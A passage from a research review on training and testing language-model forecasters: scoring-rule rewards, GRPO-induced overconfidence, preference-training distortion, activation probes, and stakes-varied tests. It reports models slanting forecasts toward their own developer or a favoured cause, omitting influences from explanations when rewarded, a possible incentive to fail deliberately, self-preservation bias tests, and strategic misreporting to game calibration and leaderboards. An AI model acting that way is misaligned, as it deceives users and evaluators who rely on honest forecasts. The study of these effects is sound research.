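Turtel and colleagues split each improvement into contributions from bias, information and noise. Bias is a tendency for forecasts to be too high or too low overall. Information is the part of the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the rest of that variation. The last three columns below give each estimated contribution as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score, with positive numbers meaning improvement. The ranking column gives the chance that an event that happened received a higher forecast than one that did not. Guessing would score 0.5.

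| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Ranking | Bias | Information | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 0.725 | – | – | – |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.043 | 0.741 | +6.1 | +1.3 | +2.6 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 0.751 | +5.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 0.735 | +6.4 | +2.2 | −0.4 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 0.737 | +6.6 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 0.737 | +3.7 | +3.7 | −1.6 |

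Every rule improved on the untrained model, and in nearly every case most of the improvement came from correcting bias. Beta(8,8) barely improved the model's poor calibration, probably because it puts very little weight on probabilities far from 50%. Most of the events were unlikely, so many forecasts should have been low. Turtel and colleagues did not test this explanation. They also used one learning rate for all five rules, and a different one might have suited Beta(8,8) better.

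The log and Brier rewards produced nearly identical Brier scores, but the log-trained model's forecasts were less noisy and the Brier-trained model's contained more information. The Brier-trained model also had a higher ranking score in this comparison, which used one training run per reward. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the comparison with three runs for each of these two rewards, both averaged 0.740 on ranking. The Brier-trained models' forecasts still contained more information and more noise, which apparently cancelled out in the ranking score.

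The log-trained models were also better calibrated on average, with a calibration error of 0.043, compared with 0.066 for the Brier-trained models. But the errors of individual log-trained runs ranged from 0.031 to 0.063 and overlapped with those of the Brier-trained runs. On 965 questions, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would show an error of roughly 0.03 by chance, so this test could barely distinguish the best runs from perfect calibration.

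The balance of noise and information in a model's forecasts matters to anyone who can generate several forecasts per question, because averaging reduces noise while keeping information. When Turtel and colleagues took the median of five forecasts, the Brier-trained model's score improved from 0.165 to 0.161 and the log-trained model's from 0.165 to 0.163. Someone using a single forecast might prefer the steadier log-trained model. These differences are small and come from one base model and one set of questions, so they don't establish a general ranking of the two scoring rules.

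### Training the search as well

The models in both studies received a prepared selection of news. In *ALPHABET*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to find its own evidence. AlphaBet, based on the open model GLM-4.5-Air, searches a dated news archive, opens articles, runs short calculations and then assigns a probability to each possible answer. It makes 16 attempts at a question on each of several dates before the event resolves, and on each date it can search only articles published by then. Training scores every attempt against the eventual outcome. Using the same outcome for different dates is legitimate because the best forecast on any date is the probability given the evidence available then, so forecasts of 40% in March and 90% in May can both be right.

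Ye and colleagues trained a language model on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, using 3,965 combinations of event and forecast date. The reward penalized malformed output and high Brier scores. The Brier score was summed over all possible answers, so it ran from 0 to 2, and lower is better. On 230 later events, training improved the model's score from 0.731 to 0.626. Giving every answer the same probability would have scored 0.771, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model without this training, scored 0.624. A version trained on only one date per event scored 0.668, and the gap between the two versions was widest for forecasts made more than two weeks before the event resolved.

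AlphaBet's average log score was still 0.40 below the crowd's, which means that it typically gave the actual outcome about two-thirds of the probability that the crowd did.

Ye and colleagues then measured the benefits of better searching and better judgment separately. They gave several models the articles that the trained and untrained models had found, and did not let them search further. Articles found by the trained model improved every model's score, but only by 0.011 to 0.016. When the trained and untrained models read the same articles, the trained one scored about 0.06 better, and with no articles it scored 0.035 better. Most of AlphaBet's gain therefore came from estimating better probabilities from the same information.

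### How a standard step in GRPO causes overconfidence

Standard GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the scores in its group, a step that all three of these projects left out. The division puts all questions on a common scale, however much their scores vary. *Uncalibrated reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) showed that the division can make models overconfident about uncertain yes-or-no outcomes. Ye and colleagues extended the analysis to questions with more than two answers.

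A small example shows why. Suppose an event is 80% likely and a model makes two attempts, stating 70% and 90%. They are equally far from the truth, so training should favour neither. If the event happens, the Brier rewards are −0.09 and −0.01, and the 90% attempt has an advantage of +0.04. If it doesn't happen, the rewards are −0.49 and −0.81, and the 90% attempt has an advantage of −0.16. On average, that gives

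0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.16 = 0.

The standard deviation of the two rewards is 0.04 if the event happens and 0.16 if it doesn't. After division, the advantages of the 90% attempt are therefore +1 and −1, which average

0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6.

Training now pushes the model towards 90%. The large loss from a confident mistake should hold the forecast back, but the division shrinks that loss to the size of the small gain from being right. If the event were only 60% likely, the undivided reward would correctly favour the 70% attempt, but the divided reward would still favour 90%.

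Ye and colleagues derive the update's target for large groups of attempts. Each outcome's target probability is its true probability divided by the standard deviation of the scores under that outcome, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 100%. (A small constant prevents division by zero.) In the example, the two outcomes get 0.8/0.04 = 20 and 0.2/0.16 = 1.25, so the target for the first is 20/21.25, or 94%.

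When all the attempts at a yes-or-no question are close to some probability p, the formula simplifies. Under any proper scoring rule, the target's odds are approximately the true odds multiplied by the odds of p. A model that already gives the correct forecast of 80%, or 4 to 1, gets a target of 16 to 1, or 94%. Once it reaches 94%, the target becomes 64 to 1, or more than 98%, and under this approximation the forecast keeps rising toward certainty.

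Ye and colleagues also tested the effect by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using first the Brier score and then the log score as the reward. With either reward, the division made both scores worse as training went on, while the model picked the right answer about as often. Most of the decline was in calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. Their proof doesn't imply that forecasts always become too extreme, because with several possible answers the division can also flatten the probabilities or shift probability from one answer to another.

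Many versions of GRPO also penalize the model for moving too far from its original version. Turtel and colleagues dropped this penalty too, since it makes training balance forecast quality against similarity to a model that may be miscalibrated.

### Rewards for being right

Most reinforcement learning on mathematics or code rewards only correct answers. The reward doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so the training doesn't favour any particular confidence level. Rewarding the probability placed on the correct answer would be worse, because it is equivalent to the plain-distance penalty and so favours overstating certainty.

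*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) studied agents that carry out multi-step tasks in simulated environments and state at each step how likely they are to succeed. In a simulated online shop, an agent trained only on the task ranked successful steps above unsuccessful ones with a probability of 0.559, barely better than chance. Agents with an added reward based on their stated confidence scored between 0.82 and 0.88. This comparison overstates the difference because the task-only agent gave a readable confidence in only 56% of cases, and the evaluation counted the rest as 50% confidence.

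The test in a simulated household gives clearer evidence because nearly all the answers were readable. Training for task success and correct formatting did not fix the poor calibration there but hardly worsened it, with the calibration error going from 0.42 to 0.43. Adding a reward based on the Brier score lowered the error to between 0.05 and 0.12.

Hathidara acknowledges that much of the improvement came from learning the base rate. Only 5.7% of the steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agents' average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%. An agent that always stated 5.7% would have had a Brier score of 0.054, and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054. They did get somewhat better at recognising early on which tasks they would fail.

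### Preference training

Developers also train language models on comparisons, in which a judge picks the better of two answers. A common way to learn from these choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives each option a positive strength and assumes that option i beats option j with probability

strength of i / (strength of i + strength of j).

The trouble starts when a developer uses a model's outcome probabilities as the strengths, since winning comparisons and happening often are different things. Suppose a central bank will hold its interest rate with probability 80% and raise it by half a point with probability 20%. It never raises by a quarter point. A truthful judge sees what the bank did and picks whichever of two candidate outcomes is closer to it. When the bank raises by half a point, "a quarter point" beats "no change". When it holds, "a quarter point" beats "half a point". The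 impossible outcome therefore wins many comparisons. If all pairs are equally common, the strengths that best fit the judge's choices are:

| Outcome | True probability | Probability after Bradley-Terry training |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 66% |
| Quarter-point rise | 0% | 25% |
| Half-point rise | 20% | 9% |

Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because these figures already assume unlimited data.

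Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models*, found the same effect in a trained model. They simulated a robot arm pushing a cube past an object it must not touch, and calculated the true probabilities of 12 outcomes by running each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error. A small language model learned these probabilities well, and its estimates of the chance of an accident on unfamiliar layouts were off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. The researchers then trained it further on comparisons from a truthful judge. This moved 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that occurred in none of the 80 runs for that push.

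The error came from the Bradley-Terry formula rather than the comparisons. When Shi and colleagues trained the model on the same comparisons with a formula that took the judge's rule into account, it placed almost no probability on those outcomes. The model trained with the Bradley-Terry formula also ended up close to the optimum they had calculated for that formula before training. Its most likely outcome was still usually right, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed most of the damage. But a robot that used its forecasts to reject pushes above a fixed level of risk wrongly rejected about 13% of pushes, up from 1.7%.

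About half of the misplaced probability fell on physically impossible outcomes, such as a cube that drops below the table but ends up on it. After Shi and colleagues removed those outcomes and retrained, about 29 percentage points still went to outcomes that never occurred, but the effect of this error on the robot's decisions became small.

This result may bear on the excessive caution that Alur and colleagues saw in o3 and blamed on training with human ratings. Preference training also made this model underconfident, by making it spread its probability too widely. But the evidence is indirect, because chatbot raters judge whole answers and usually don't know what will happen, whereas this judge knew the outcome and compared only distances. Shi and colleagues also used one small model and one task, and they didn't include the penalty, common in preference training, for departing from the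 original model.

### Would a calibrator have done as well?

None of the forecasting studies here compares score-based training with an external calibrator given the same resolved questions and computing budget, which would be the most useful comparison for a developer. Turtel and colleagues compared their trained models only with one another and with the uncorrected original model.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much a calibrator could have improved the forecasts without training. The untrained GPT-OSS-120B had a calibration error of 0.110 over ten bins. Shifting the forecasts in each bin to remove their average error would lower the Brier score by the average squared gap, which is at least 0.110², or 0.012. Training lowered the score by about 0.021. A calibrator might therefore have delivered more than half of that gain by fitting about ten numbers, one for each bin, whereas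 training required 51,200 written answers. The estimate favors the calibrator because it fits and tests the correction on the same questions.

The rest of the gain is harder to get without training. A calibrator that only stretches or shrinks forecasts can't improve their ranking, and training raised the ranking score from 0.725 to about 0.74. A calibrator also can't reproduce AlphaBet's better searches. Developers can use both training and a calibrator, but the calibrator has less to correct in a model that is already well trained.

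### When the outcome depends on the model

The case for proper scoring rules assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Training on past events satisfies this assumption, because the tariff decision was final before the model first tried to predict it. Ye and colleagues state the assumption in their proof, and *Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as independent of the model.

Hathidara's agents, by contrast, predict their own success, so an agent rewarded only for accurate confidence could get a perfect score by failing on purpose and stating 0%. If an agent that tries has a chance s of succeeding and reports s honestly, its expected Brier reward, measured as one minus the squared error, is 1 − s(1 − s). Deliberate failure earns 1, which is better unless success is certain. Hathidara's live training removed this incentive by also rewarding success. With equal weights, trying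 earns s + 1 − s(1 − s) = 1 + s², which is more than 1 whenever success is possible. Consistent with this, the agents' success rate stayed at about 20%.

Forecasters of public events could face a similar problem once people act on their forecasts and developers retrain them on the results. The risk would depend largely on how the retraining works. If the model makes new attempts at the old question and the algorithm scores all of them against the one recorded outcome, no attempt is rewarded for having changed that outcome. If the algorithm instead rewards each published forecast according to what followed, a forecast that made its own event more predictable would earn a higher score. *Future-as-Label* mentions work on feedback from deployed models but does not evaluate it, and Xu and colleagues list how to handle such feedback among the field's open problems.

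## Testing for slanted and withheld forecasts

Calibrators and score-based training can both fail to remove a slant on a few sensitive questions, or on questions that won't resolve for years. Two studies from July 2026 look for hidden errors in other ways. One compares a model's answers to opposite questions. The other compares a model's stated confidence with an estimate taken from its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

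### Asking about success and failure separately

Calibration error can miss even a large directional bias because opposite errors cancel. Suppose a forecaster gives 70% to equally many good and bad events, and the good ones happen 60% of the time and the bad ones 80%. The forecaster is ten points too optimistic about both kinds, but its calibration error is zero because 70% of the events happen overall. On the good events alone its error would be 0.10, but a pessimist who gave them 50% would have the same error, because the measure does not depend on the direction of the error.

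Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, try to recover the sign without waiting for outcomes. They give a model a short scenario, such as a student preparing for an exam who finds some topics unfamiliar. In separate prompts, they ask for the probability that the student passes and the probability that the student does not. If the answers, in percent, are s⁺ and s⁻, then

Skew = s⁺ − (100 − s⁻) = s⁺ + s⁻ − 100.

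Answers of 70% and 40% give a skew of +10, which Cho and Koshiyama count as optimism. They averaged the skew over 60 scenarios for 16 models.

| Developer | Average skew, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Zhipu | GLM-4.7-flash +16.6, GLM-4.5-Air +5.0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.3-70B +13.1 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4-mini +13.1, GPT-5.4 +10.0, GPT-OSS-120B +6.3 |
| Mistral | Mistral Large +12.2, Mistral Small +9.6 |
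| Alibaba | Qwen3-235B +11.2, Qwen3-Next-80B +9.6 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 +10.3 |
| Google | Gemini Flash 3 +5.1, Gemini Pro 3.1 +4.2 |
| Anthropic | Haiku 4.5 +6.1, Opus 4.6 −5.1, Sonnet 4.6 −7.7 |

None of these averages is plausibly due to chance. When a scenario stated the base rate, every model repeated it and the skew disappeared, so the models can answer opposite questions consistently when they don't have to estimate anything.

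However, the skew measures how far the two answers' sum is from 100%, not optimism in the ordinary sense. Let t be the true probability of success, and let a and b be the errors in the two answers, so that s⁺ = t + a and s⁻ = 100 − t + b. The skew is then a + b. An optimist overestimates success and underestimates failure, so a is positive, b is negative, and they tend to cancel. If the true probabilities are 60% for success and 40% for failure, a model that gives 80% and 20% has a skew of zero, while one that gives 70% and 50% has a skew of +20, although it overestimates both outcomes equally. Cho and Koshiyama's opening example, 70% for success and 15% for failure, has a skew of −15, which their formula counts as pessimism.

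They published six models' average answers from a smaller pilot. The last column below averages the chance of success that each answer implies, so for GPT-5.4-mini it is the average of 57.3% and 44.2% (100% − 55.8%).

| Model | Success | Failure | Skew | Implied chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3% | 55.8% | +13.1 | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2% | 55.5% | +9.7 | 49% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 49.8% | 56.4% | +6.1 | 47% |
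| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8% | 51.2% | +5.0 | 51% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1% | 55.6% | +3.8 | 46% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4% | 48.9% | −7.7 | 47% |

GPT-5.4, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1 count as optimistic even though they gave failure a higher average probability than success. Sonnet 4.6 counts as pessimistic but implies about the same chance of success as Haiku 4.5. Cho and Koshiyama acknowledge that GPT-5.4-mini overestimates both probabilities rather than favouring success. A positive skew may therefore mean only that a model overestimates the probability of whichever outcome the question names. Asking about pairs of opposite outcomes that are neither good nor bad would help to separate this tendency from optimism.

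The test can prove that some answers are wrong. If two answers that should add up to 100% add up to 113%, at least one is off by 6.5 points or more, whatever happens later.

Cho and Koshiyama also compared eleven models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The skew fell in all five Qwen models, by 5.6 to 16.2 points, and rose in all four Llama models, by 15.2 to 40.9 points. These results support the claim that post-training moves the skew in the same direction within a model family, but not the paper's stronger conclusion that it sets the sign of the bias. The Llama models all ended above zero, but the Qwen models ended on both sides of zero, at +9.0, −21.4, −15.5, +2.1 and −0.1. For two of the Llama models, only about 60% of the answers from before post-training were readable.

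### Estimating confidence from activations

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) mainly studies EF-8B, a forecaster that the company Eternis built from the open model Qwen3-8B. The questions come from OpenForesight, a collection of open-ended questions about news events, such as which court will hold the first hearing of a rapper charged with a terror offence. EF-8B usually reads five news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives a short answer and its estimate of the probability that the answer is right.

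The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that takes EF-8B's activations as input. They ran EF-8B on the training questions and recorded its activations at every word or word fragment. The probe compresses these into a small table of how learned features vary together across the text, then combines the entries into one number using fitted weights. Training adjusts only the probe, not EF-8B, to predict whether each answer turned out to be right. The researchers tried all 36 layers and chose layer 21, near the end of the reasoning. They also trained probes on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, using 11,835 answers for each.

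The ranking columns below give the chance that a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Calibration error, stated | Calibration error, probe | Ranking, stated | Ranking, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EF-8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 0.758 | 0.756 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

EF-8B was overconfident when it stated high probabilities. Answers it assigned a 93% probability were right 70% of the time, and those it assigned 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe also had a lower calibration error than EF-8B on questions from two news sources outside the training set, by 0.025 and 0.038.

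For EF-8B, this doesn't show that the model had a better forecast and withheld it. The probe was trained on outcomes, as a calibrator is, while the stated confidence was not corrected in this way. Since the two ranked answers equally well, a calibrator fitted to the stated confidence might have closed much of the gap. Sarfati and colleagues tried this on competition mathematics, using a model trained to state calibrated confidence. The calibration error was 0.125 for the stated confidence after isotonic regression and 0.143 for the probe.

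The results for GLM-4.5-Air are better evidence of unreported information, because a calibrator can't produce the probe's better ranking. The probe's advantage remained in cases where the reasoning hadn't yet mentioned a probability. In a similar check on GLM-4.7-Flash, the remaining advantage was small enough to be due to chance.

EF-8B's overconfidence doesn't look strategic either. The prompts describe a reward based on the Brier score, so giving 75% confidence to an answer with a 44% chance of being right lowers the expected reward by about 0.10.

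### Testing the written reasoning

The researchers also tested whether EF-8B's reasoning reveals which evidence drives its forecasts. They removed news articles one at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability moved by more than five points. In 107 of those 460 (23%), which they call cases of "stealth influence", the reasoning changed no more than it normally does between repeated runs.

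Chance could explain some of these cases. Each forecast was an average of three runs. If single runs on the same prompt have a standard deviation of ten points, the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of about eight points, even if the missing article was irrelevant. The measure of change in the reasoning is also crude. It compares words and character sequences, so it could miss a different argument made in similar language.

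EF-8B disclosed its use of false evidence much more often. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model adopted the article's claim and cited the article on 81% of 489 questions, and adopted the claim without mentioning the article on 2.5%. This shows that the model is easy to mislead, but not that it tends to leave the misleading source out of its explanation.

Sarfati and colleagues call their probe a "lie detector" because its output moved in the same direction as the stated forecast in 84% of all cases, and in 79% of the cases where removing an article left the reasoning unchanged. But this agreement suggests that EF-8B's stated forecast did reflect its changed estimate. The text left out the reason for the change, which an auditor can find without a probe by running the prompt with and without the article.

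The written reasoning may play little part in producing the forecast. When the researchers made a larger version, EF-32B, answer without reasoning, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions and stated nearly the same confidence. If the forecast is mostly settled before the model writes its reasoning, the explanation can be incomplete without being deceptive.

A probe can also find information that the model never uses in its forecast. For example, activations carry information about a question's topic. If EF-8B were usually wrong about court venues, a probe could learn to lower its estimate for such questions even if nothing in the model linked that topic to error. Researchers could check whether the model uses the information by altering the activations the probe relies on and seeing whether the stated forecast changes. Without such a test, a gap between the probe's estimate and the stated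 forecast shows only that someone could extract a better estimate from the model.

### Changing only the stakes

Evaluators would get better evidence of strategy by asking the same question twice and changing only who will read the answer, what depends on it, or how it will be scored. The changed detail must carry no information about the event. The evidence is stronger if the slant reverses when the stakes do. *OptimismBench* comes close to changing the audience, since some of its prompts describe the person in the scenario as "you" or as a friend asking for advice. This changed the two tested models' results by less than two points, which is evidence against flattery as the source of their skew.

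In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) varied the stakes when asking models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. In some prompts, the user added that an estimate above a threshold would send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause. Other prompts reversed the rule. The threshold was the model's own median estimate when no money was at stake, so an unaffected model's estimates would favor the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favored it about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 58% of the time.

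These are estimates of present quantities, not forecasts, but they meet the criterion well because a donation rule provides no evidence about giraffes. The models' reasoning is further evidence. Claude Opus 4.7's estimates drifted upwards as it worked through a problem when a high answer helped the good cause, and downwards when a low one did. Claude models often wrote that they were ignoring the bet, whereas Qwen3.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often wrote that they were taking it into account.

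Betley and colleagues also tested forecasts that bear on a model's own developer. In one test, the user was considering an investment in a named AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst within five years. In another, the user quoted a post arguing that large language models would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), and asked how likely such models from any company were to lead to it. Only the company tagged in the post varied. The table shows how far the average forecast moved, in percentage points, when the prompt named the model's own developer instead of another company.

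| Model | Chance that the bubble bursts | Chance of AGI through language models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −2.3 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.5 | +3.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −3.2 | +2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | +0.1 | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +1.2 | −3.9 |

The Claude forecasts moved in Anthropic's favour, the GPT forecasts hardly moved on average, and Gemini's moved against Google. Shifts on the bubble question may not reflect bias, because a model might think the question is about the named company's prospects. The AGI question mostly rules out this explanation because it covers any company.

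A single shift doesn't establish a motive, because company names can evidently move forecasts for reasons other than loyalty. In one wording of the AGI question, naming Google lowered Gemini's forecast by 9.7 points, more than any Claude model's forecast moved in that test, but in another wording it raised the forecast by 0.4 points. The case for a preference is stronger for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which favoured Anthropic in all three wordings of both tests. Their reasoning on the bubble question often referred to a conflict of interest but rarely to its effect on the forecast.

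By the definition used here, the donation results are strategic bias, and the two Claude models' forecasts probably are too. Neither result shows that the models withheld a more accurate forecast, because the estimate itself may have shifted, as Claude Opus 4.7's drifting giraffe counts suggest. Combining the two methods could help distinguish these possibilities. If naming Anthropic changed the stated forecast but not the output of a probe trained on neutral questions, that would be evidence of a withheld forecast. If both changed, the estimate itself would more likely be slanted.

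### Forecasts about the model itself

The closest evidence on models' forecasts of their own future comes from *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort, 2026), which measured how often models behaved in certain ways across nine evaluations and asked them to predict those rates. The predictions were almost unrelated to the behaviour, with a correlation of 0.04. The correlation rose to 0.24 when models saw the exact test items, but asking about "capable AI agents in general" gave 0.28. Models predicted less harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent, which could be a self-serving slant or a result of training that repeatedly describes the model as harmless.

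A model might have more at stake when predicting its own retirement or retraining than when predicting behaviour in a test. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tells a model that it is either the system in use or its proposed replacement, then asks whether the company should switch. Researchers could adapt this design by asking instead for the probability that the replacement will perform better. An unbiased forecaster should give the same probability in both roles.

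### Changing only the score

Researchers can vary the announced score in the same way. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) asks for medical probabilities with and without a statement that they will be graded by the Brier score. Because that score is proper, an honest forecaster has no reason to change its answer, although the announcement might make a model work more carefully. An improper score, such as the plain-distance penalty, would give a clearer test. That penalty rewards exaggeration, so if announcing it made a model's forecasts jump towards certainty, the model would be adjusting them to suit the score.

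*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports such behaviour in explanations rather than forecasts. Models chose from a menu of reports about which factors had influenced them. When the prompt listed each report's expected payoff, they overwhelmingly chose to leave factors out if the rule rewarded omission and to report truthfully if it rewarded honesty. When they had to work out the payoffs from a description of the rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest expected payoff. This suggests that models respond strongly to incentives that are spelled out but are much worse at identifying them on their own.

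A change in scoring can also improve forecasts for reasons unrelated to strategy. In *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*, Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) asked models how far to trust reports from people whose descriptions varied by race. In a repeated version, they scored the models' trust and revealed after each round whether the report had been true. The gap in trust between Black and white people with identical records fell below 0.02 by the last rounds in four of five model configurations. But the models received a score and new evidence together, so they may just have learned whom to trust. A test for strategy would have to announce the score without revealing any outcomes.

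## Forecasters that exploit the calibration test or the ranking

Under a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score, a forecaster that can't influence events gets its best expected score by reporting honestly. But evaluators often reward something else, such as first place on a leaderboard or a calibration error below some limit, and a forecaster can sometimes do better on these by misreporting.

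### Betting on one big event

Many benchmark questions can depend on the same event. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecaster in September 2024 predicting political and economic events of 2025, many of which depend on who wins the US presidential election. An honest forecaster averages over the two possible winners. But a forecaster has a better chance of topping the ranking if it picks a winner and answers every question as if that candidate had already won.

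Suppose the race is even, and each event has a 90% chance if one candidate wins and a 10% chance if the other does. The honest forecast is then 50% for every question. The table shows the expected Brier score per question, where lower is better.

| Strategy | Bet turns out right | Bet turns out wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Bet on one candidate | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.41 |

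Betting on one candidate makes a forecaster's average score much worse, but with enough questions it beats honest forecasting half the time. If two entrants bet on opposite candidates, one of them always finishes ahead of the honest forecaster. Paleka and colleagues give a similar example using the log score, so the choice of proper rule doesn't matter. A proper rule makes honesty the best strategy on average across the possible election results, but a ranking uses only the scores from the result that occurred.

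Some human forecasters already try to exploit the ranking. Paleka and colleagues quote the winner of a 2022 contest, who tried "to deliberately structure my answers to maximize my probability of winning" and considered how many competitors had made similar predictions.

An AI forecaster can benefit from overconfident bets without planning to. A developer who tests many versions on the same questions and keeps the best one will tend to pick a version whose overconfident guess about the election happened to be right. That version's score then overstates how well it will do next time. Paleka and colleagues thought it unclear whether the language models of 2025 made such bets, because the models' answers to related questions were often inconsistent.

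Adding questions helps only if they don't all depend on the same event, and an event like the COVID-19 pandemic affects nearly everything. Paleka and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting scores for risk and testing forecasters on several separate periods, both of which are practices from finance. Each period needs its own starting date, so that an event such as the 2024 election is uncertain in only one of them.

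Suppose the example above had four periods, each with its own even race. The gambler would then beat the honest forecaster only by winning all four bets, a 1 in 16 chance, because three wins out of four give an average of exactly 0.25, which is a tie. But if sixteen gamblers enter and cover every combination of winners, one of them will still come first. A leaderboard with many entrants therefore needs more periods to give the same protection.

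### Repairing a calibration record

In a calibration test, a forecaster can use later forecasts to offset earlier bad luck. Suppose it gave ten events a 50% chance and only three happened. If it also gives a 50% chance to the next four events, which are nearly certain, and all four happen, its record at 50% improves to 7 out of 14.

| Forecasts for the last four events | Calibration error | Brier score |
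|---|---|---|
| Near 100% (honest) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 50% (repaired) | 0 | 0.25 |

The repaired record is perfectly calibrated, but the forecaster achieved this by hiding what it knew about four events.

*Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a forecaster can always cancel its calibration error by misreporting later events. Events come in blocks of three: a fair coin toss, something that never happens, and something that always happens. The honest forecasts are 50%, 0% and 100%. After 100 blocks, the number of heads will typically differ from 50 by about four, so the honest forecaster shows some calibration error. A strategic forecaster also says 50% for each toss, but after heads it says 50% for the impossible event, and after tails it says 50% for the certain one. Every block then has two forecasts of 50%, exactly one of which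 comes true, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167.

The trick works even when no event is certain. Haghtalab and colleagues prove this for any sequence of independent events whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. They measure calibration with the smooth calibration error, which replaces bins with weights that change gradually as the forecast changes. Over T forecasts, an honest forecaster's total error grows at least in proportion to √T, while a strategic forecaster can keep it to a power of log T, which grows far more slowly.

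### Calibration without knowledge

The strategic forecasters above knew the probabilities, but Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can become calibrated without knowing anything about the process it is forecasting. They treat forecasting as a game against Nature, which may choose the outcomes to make the forecaster look bad.

A forecaster that follows a fixed rule can be made to fail the calibration test. If Nature knows the rule, it can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points. Foster and Vohra let the forecaster randomise, so Nature may know the method but must choose the weather before learning that day's random choice. The forecaster can then bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run.

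One simple procedure keeps a tally for each permitted forecast (0%, 10%, 20% and so on), recording how far the number of rainy days is above or below what was forecast. At 0% it can never rain too seldom, and at 100% it can never rain too often. So unless some tally is exactly balanced, there must be two neighbouring forecasts with too many rainy days at the lower one and too few at the higher one. The forecaster chooses randomly between those two.

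Suppose it has rained on three more days than expected after forecasts of 60%, and on three fewer than expected after forecasts of 70%. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between the two forecasts. If it rains, the imbalance at 60% grows by 0.4 or the imbalance at 70% shrinks by 0.3, depending on the forecast. If it stays dry, the imbalance at 60% shrinks by 0.6 or the imbalance at 70% grows by 0.7. Either way, the total imbalance grows by 0.05 on average, so an opponent who controlled the weather would gain nothing by choosing one kind over the other. Using steps smaller than 10 percentage points reduces this growth, and the forecaster uses a weighted coin when the two imbalances differ in size.

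*Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022) gives a shorter proof that doesn't spell out a procedure. If the forecaster knew Nature's strategy, it could state each day's true chance of rain. The minimax theorem, a result about two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, then implies that a single randomised strategy works against every strategy Nature might use. Hart also shows that N³ forecasts are enough to guarantee a calibration error of at most 1/N, so 1,000 forecasts are enough for an error of 0.1 and a million for an error of 0.01.

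A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence of expertise. In the lecture post *Calibrated Games* (Theory of Computing Report, 2026), Ben Recht describes the method as bookkeeping and argues that it extends to many other tests, including calibration within groups, if the evaluator announces them in advance. However, calibrated forecasts can still lack sharpness, so the method cannot replace knowledge of the events. It also requires each outcome to be known before the next forecast, so it does not help with a hundred questions that all resolve next year.

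### Calibration measures that reward honesty

Haghtalab and colleagues call a calibration measure truthful if a forecaster minimises its expected penalty by stating the true probability of each event, given everything it has seen so far. Truthfulness alone is easy to achieve, since a measure that always equals zero is truthful, and so is the Brier score. But a calibration measure should also approach zero for calibrated forecasts as the data grow (completeness) and stay above zero for miscalibrated ones (soundness). The Brier score isn't complete, because correctly forecasting 50% for every toss of a fair coin scores 0.25 however many tosses there are.

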